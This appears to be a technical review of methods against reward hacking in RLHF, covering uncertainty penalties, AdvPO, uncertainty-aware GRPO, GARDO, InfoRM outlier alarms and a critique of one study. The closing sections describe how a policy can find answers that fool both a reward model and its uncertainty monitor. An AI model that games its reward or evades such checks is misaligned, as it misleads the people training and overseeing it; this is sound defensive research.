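Suppose answer A has an estimated reward of 8 with an uncertainty of 0.5, and answer B has 10 with an uncertainty of 3. Without a penalty for uncertainty, training favours B. Subtracting the uncertainty with a weight of 1 gives 7.5 for A and 7 for B, so training favours A. With a weight below 0.8, training still favours B.

Optimising the worst plausible reward gives the same result here if "plausible" means within one uncertainty of the estimate. The two approaches differ when the worst case must be a single reward function for all answers, as in AdvPO below.

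Filtering removes answers whose uncertainty exceeds a limit, however high their reward is. With a limit of 1, it would remove B even if B's reward were 20 ± 3, when its lowest plausible reward would be far above A's.

Hahami and colleagues show that several rules for ensembles are special cases of one formula:

effective reward = −β · log( average of exp(−r/β) )

A large β gives the ensemble's average, and a β near 0 gives its lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes a simpler rule, the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 10 and two give it 0, so the mean is 8. With β = 10, the full formula gives 7.0 and the simpler rule gives 7.1. With β = 1, the full formula gives 1.6 and the simpler rule gives −0.9, which is below every model's score. Hahami and colleagues recommend the simpler rule for small ensembles,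 although a variance estimated from five models has a relative error of about 71%.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a reciprocal discount instead of subtraction. Its uncertainty estimate combines disagreement within an ensemble with simulated disagreement between human judges. Scores from a reward model trained on comparisons have an arbitrary zero point, so plain division would be risky. For example, halving a score of −10 gives −5, so uncertainty would raise the score of a bad answer.

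### AdvPO

In 2024, the main uncertainty-based defence was to subtract an ensemble's variance from its average reward, which required running several reward models during training. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvPO, which needs only one reward model.

Their reward model has a linear head with weights φ, which turns the last-layer features e into a score. The rest of the network had learned from huge amounts of text, so they expected its features to generalise. The head's weights came only from the preference data, so they looked for the uncertainty there:

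u = b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

M = λ · I + sum of e eᵀ over all answers in the preference data

The constant b sets the width of the confidence interval. The features define a kernel, eᵀe′, which measures how similar a new answer is to the training answers. This kernel is linear, so it can miss gaps in the training data in the same way as the linear head of a Bayesian reward model. The proof that u bounds the reward model's error, up to a constant, assumes an infinitely wide network.

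The matrix M adds up the features of single answers, whereas the Bayesian linear head adds up the differences between compared answers. Suppose the data contain 99 comparisons between a long and a short answer, both with computer code. These comparisons provide no information about how much people value code, so the linear head gives a short answer with code its full starting uncertainty of 1. With b = λ = 1, AdvPO's formula gives the same answer an uncertainty of 0.1, because the data contain many answers with code. AdvPO's u therefore measures how familiar an answer is, which can differ from how much information the comparisons provide about its value.

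AdvPO trains the policy against the worst weights φ within the confidence region:

maximise over policies, minimise over φ: average of φᵀe(policy's answer) − average of φᵀe(reference answer) − β · KL

Reference answers are acceptable answers to the same prompts, written by people or by the starting model. Let φ̂ be the trained weights, and g the average features of the policy's answers minus those of the reference answers. The inner minimum then has an exact solution:

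φ̂ᵀg − b · √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g)

The penalty applies to the average features of the policy's answers, so it is milder than penalizing each answer separately. Suppose M is diag(100, 1), b is 1, and the policy writes answers with features (1, 1) and (1, −1) equally often, leaving out the reference answers. Each answer has an uncertainty of about 1, so separate penalties would also average about 1. The average features are (1, 0), which have an uncertainty of only 0.1, because any error in φ's second weight raises one answer's score and lowers the other's by the same amount. The policy's average reward is therefore fairly certain, although either answer alone could be bad.

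Zhang and colleagues first tested the uncertainty estimate u with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy and policy, all from the LLaMA family. They used two datasets, Anthropic HH (conversations with an assistant) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts). During ordinary training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, u generally rose as the proxy and gold scores moved apart. The disagreement of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked this gap less well, especially on TL;DR, and using five did not help. With AdvPO, u stayed stable and the gold score stayed high.

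They then trained reward models on real human preferences. Both GPT-4 and human labellers compared the resulting policies' answers, because the order of the answers biased GPT-4's judgments. The table shows the percentages of comparisons that AdvPO won and lost. The rest were ties.

| Opponent | HH, won | HH, lost | TL;DR, won | TL;DR, lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0 | 20.0 | 75 | 18 |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5 | 25.0 | 55 | 39 |
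| Same u, subtracted from each answer | 36.0 | 24.5 | 67 | 30 |
| Ensemble of three 3-billion models | 43.0 | 30.5 | 77 | 20 |
| Ensemble of five LoRA adapters | 65.5 | 19.0 | 84 | 16 |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5 | 30.5 | 74 | 17 |

AdvPO beat every method it was compared with. On TL;DR, where the reference answers were of high quality, it led plain PPO by 57 points and PPO with reference answers by 16, so the reference answers seem to explain much of its lead. The comparison with the first ensemble is fair for a fixed amount of memory, but each model in that ensemble was less than half the size of AdvPO's reward model. The test included no ensemble of full-size models, so it doesn't settle whether feature-based uncertainty is better than ensemble disagreement.

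### Uncertainty-aware GRPO and gated penalties

Many newer systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and computes an advantage for each. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

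In the example from Pan and colleagues of a prompt that asks for a brief tip, the group has four answers with a mean reward of 9. The long, repetitive answer with a score of 20 has an advantage of +1.66, and the short, useful one with a score of 8 has −0.15. Their method uses the width of a conformal prediction interval, not latent distance, to estimate each reward's noise variance. It subtracts the average noise variance from the group's variance to get a signal variance, then computes

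advantage = [ signal variance / (signal variance + own noise variance) ] · (reward − mean) / √(signal variance)

The rewards in the example have a variance of about 44. Suppose the long answer has a noise variance of 100 and the other three answers each have a noise variance of 1. The signal variance is then about 18, and the long answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40. But the short answer's advantage becomes −0.22, slightly worse than before, because the mean still includes the unreliable score of 20. A mean that gave unreliable scores less weight would fix this. A very uncertain answer can also stop the policy from learning from the whole group. If the long answer's noise variance exceeded about 173, the estimated signal variance would be almost zero, and so would all four advantages.

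Pan and colleagues' main experiments test reward prediction on fixed data. On the half of the UltraFeedback test answers with the lowest uncertainty under each method, their model explained 79.4% of the variance in the ratings, and the best competing method explained 77.0%. They list broader tests of policy training as future work.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trains image generators as policies and applies the KL penalty only to the images with the most uncertain rewards, about 10% of each batch. The method also resets the reference model from time to time, so that the penalty doesn't hold the policy close to an outdated starting point.

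GARDO estimates an image's uncertainty by comparing its rank on the training reward with its ranks on two other reward models. Suppose an image scores higher than 95% of its batch on the training reward, but higher than only 40% and 30% on the other two, which average 35%. Its uncertainty is 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. GARDO uses latent distance only to encourage variety, by multiplying an image's advantage, if positive, by the distance to the nearest other image in the group.

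The table shows two experiments with the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. One rewarded legible text and the other rewarded following instructions about objects. HPSv3 is a model of human preferences that was not used in training.

| Method | Text reward | HPSv3 | Object reward | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 0.95 | 6.73 |
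| GRPO, KL penalty on all images | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO without the variety bonus | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

GARDO achieved nearly the same training reward as unpenalised GRPO with much less loss of quality. The variety bonus accounts for part of the gain, and the table doesn't separate the effect of gating from that of resetting the reference model. The disagreement score can mark an ugly image with perfectly legible text as uncertain, even if its text reward is correct, because one of the extra models rates beauty.

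### Outliers in a reward model's latent space

Answers that exploited the reward model InfoRM were outliers in its latent space, so *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* subtracts a penalty from each answer's reward. The penalty is proportional to the answer's Mahalanobis distance in that space from the starting model's answers, not from the reward model's training data. It is therefore like a KL penalty in latent space. A change of wording that doesn't change the features isn't penalized, whereas an ordinary KL penalty applies to any change in the probabilities of words.

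The same distance can be monitored during training. If the features of ordinary answers follow a normal distribution, about 1% of those answers should lie beyond the 99% limit. A much larger share of the policy's answers beyond that limit suggests that the policy is exploiting the reward model, and training can stop early.

With Llama2-7B on prompts about helpfulness, InfoRM with the distance penalty won 50.3% of comparisons against a mean-minus-variance ensemble and lost 15.9%. Without the penalty, it won 48.7% and lost 15.6%, so most of the lead came from the reward model itself. When the two versions of InfoRM were compared directly, the one with the penalty won 28.2% and lost 24.2%. The penalty helped more on prompts about harmlessness, where that version won 39.2% and lost 16.3%. GPT-4 judged these comparisons and also decided which answers counted as exploiting the reward model.

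The alarm may not work with an ordinary reward model. *InfoRM* (2024), which introduced the method, found that outliers in a standard reward model's latent space did not always correspond to over-optimised answers. This seems to conflict with the results for AdvPO, which used standard features. However, Zhang and colleagues tracked average uncertainty during training, and an average can rise even if single outliers are unreliable signs of over-optimisation.

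In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) turn the idea behind random network distillation into a penalty. They train a small network on the policy's typical answers to predict the reward model's latent features, and subtract its prediction error from the reward. They tested this on best-of-N selection, in which a policy writes N answers and the reward model picks one. The policy's weights don't change, but a large N still favours answers that the reward model overrates. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at N = 512 on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning problems (BigBench-Hard). They trained the small network only on GSM8K.

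| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward minus prediction error | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Lowest prediction error | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

Familiarity alone did almost as well as the combination on GSM8K and better on the other two, so the reward model contributed little. In one example, the penalty moved a wordy, wrong answer from first to 996th out of 1,000. The answer also wasn't in the required format, which a simple rule could have caught.

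With the same penalty weight, predicting the reward model's features gave 81.0% on GSM8K at N = 512, while predicting a random network's features gave 74.9%. A more accurate predictor did not detect unfamiliar answers better, apparently because it predicted their features well too.

### Pessimism's Paradox

*Pessimism's Paradox* (June 2026) reports that conservative training can make later over-optimisation worse. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on UltraFeedback preferences with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the policy without a separate reward model. A constant β controls how closely the policy stays to its starting model. They then trained each policy on GSM8K problems against an ensemble of three reward models.

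| β | Damage score | Cosine distance to centroid | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | about 0.175 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | not stated | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | about 0.163 | 2.09 |

The paper reports rank correlations with β of +1 for damage and disagreement and −1 for distance. Each correlation is based on only three settings. Three values can be ordered in six ways, so the probability of getting a perfect rising order by chance is one in six, and the probability of a perfect order in either direction is one in three. A rank test on three points therefore cannot reach the reported significance of p < 0.05. The paper recommends at least three repeated runs per setting but does not report the spread of its own results.

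The distance result is weak for other reasons too. Cosine distances of 0.175 and 0.163 correspond to angles of about 34 and 33 degrees. The paper doesn't report how far the training answers lie from the centroid, so it is unclear whether either distance is small. Cosine distance also doesn't depend on the length of a feature vector, so it stays the same when the features are tripled, while a linear head's uncertainty triples.

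A single centroid can make an unfamiliar answer look completely familiar. Suppose half the training answers have features (1, 0) and half have (0, 1), so the centroid is (0.5, 0.5). A new answer with features (1, 1) has a cosine distance of 0 to the centroid, even though its distance to every training answer is 0.29. Distance to the nearest training answers, or to a separate centroid for each cluster, would be a better measure.

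The damage score also has problems. It adds up the times when the proxy reward exceeds the true reward, each measured relative to its starting value. This gap was negative for most of training, which by the paper's formula means that the true reward had grown more, but the text describes it as the proxy overestimating performance. For the lowest β, the gap reached −3 million, which could happen if the first accuracy measurement was zero, because the formula would then divide by about 0.0000001.

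The proposed explanation is that a higher β makes the policy's output less varied. But the measured entropy stayed between 0.81 and 0.82 in all three cases, and in the appendix the researchers conclude from their proof that entropy rises with β, the opposite of the stated proposition. They also used β to set the penalty in the second stage of training, so they can't isolate the effect of the first stage. An ensemble could still plausibly disagree more about answers nearer the centroid, but the study is poor evidence that conservative training causes over-optimisation.

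### Familiar answers that the model misjudges

An uncertainty penalty is meant for answers unlike the training data, so it can't correct a mistake the reward model learned from that data. Suppose the people who compared answers usually preferred the longer one, even when it contained errors. The reward model would learn from thousands of such comparisons to score long, wrong answers highly. These answers would be close to the training data, and the members of an ensemble trained on the same comparisons would give them similar scores.

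More labels of the same kind would lower the uncertainty without fixing the mistake. Better labels or a second source of judgement, such as checking the facts, would help. Even for the supported answers in Dai and colleagues' study, the proxy disagreed with the gold model in about a quarter of comparisons.

The opposite error is to penalise a good answer because it is unfamiliar. A new, shorter proof may look unlike anything in the training data, and a strong penalty would teach the policy to avoid it. Distance from the training data can't distinguish the proof from a meaningless answer that also scores highly.

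### Searching for answers that fool both

As with offline agents, training on a penalised reward favours answers whose reward is overestimated and whose uncertainty is underestimated. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but highly rated, and the uncertainty estimate detects 99% of these. Random sampling would produce an undetected bad answer only about once in 100,000 tries, but when a policy finds one during training, the high reward makes the policy produce it more often.

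The danger is greatest when the reward and the uncertainty are computed from the same features, as in AdvPO. If a bad answer's features match those of good training answers, its estimated reward will be high and its estimated uncertainty low. Feature collapse makes such matches possible, and optimisation can find them, as Smith and colleagues showed by searching for images with nearly identical features.

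One option is to limit the search. Best-of-512 selection can't make any answer more than 512 times as likely as before, so an answer with a probability of one in a billion stays extremely rare. A KL penalty also restrains the policy, though less strictly. Both methods also give up some improvement.

Another approach is to use separate models for the reward and the uncertainty, as GARDO does, so that a bad answer escapes detection only if all of them are wrong about it. This helps only to the extent that their errors differ, and Hahami and colleagues cite evidence that ensemble members can share failure modes.

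Dai and colleagues restrict the policy more directly. Their method gives the lowest possible value to any token that is unsupported under their model of the training answers, and leaves other values unchanged. In theory, the policy then learns to use only supported tokens. But it could still exploit errors in that model, or combine supported tokens into an answer that the reward model scores incorrectly.

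The search can also improve the reward model. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), a policy learns to find answers that one reward model rates highly and another rates poorly. If an answer's uncertainty is significantly higher than that of ordinary answers, the method adds it to the reward model's training data. This repairs errors on which the models disagree, but the policy isn't trained to find errors they share.

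AdvPO's results give some evidence that an uncertainty penalty can still work when a policy is optimised against it. Stable uncertainty during training could also mean that the policy had learned to exploit errors in the estimate, but the high gold score makes this less likely. A harder test would train a policy to find answers with a high proxy reward, low uncertainty and a low gold score, then count how many it finds.
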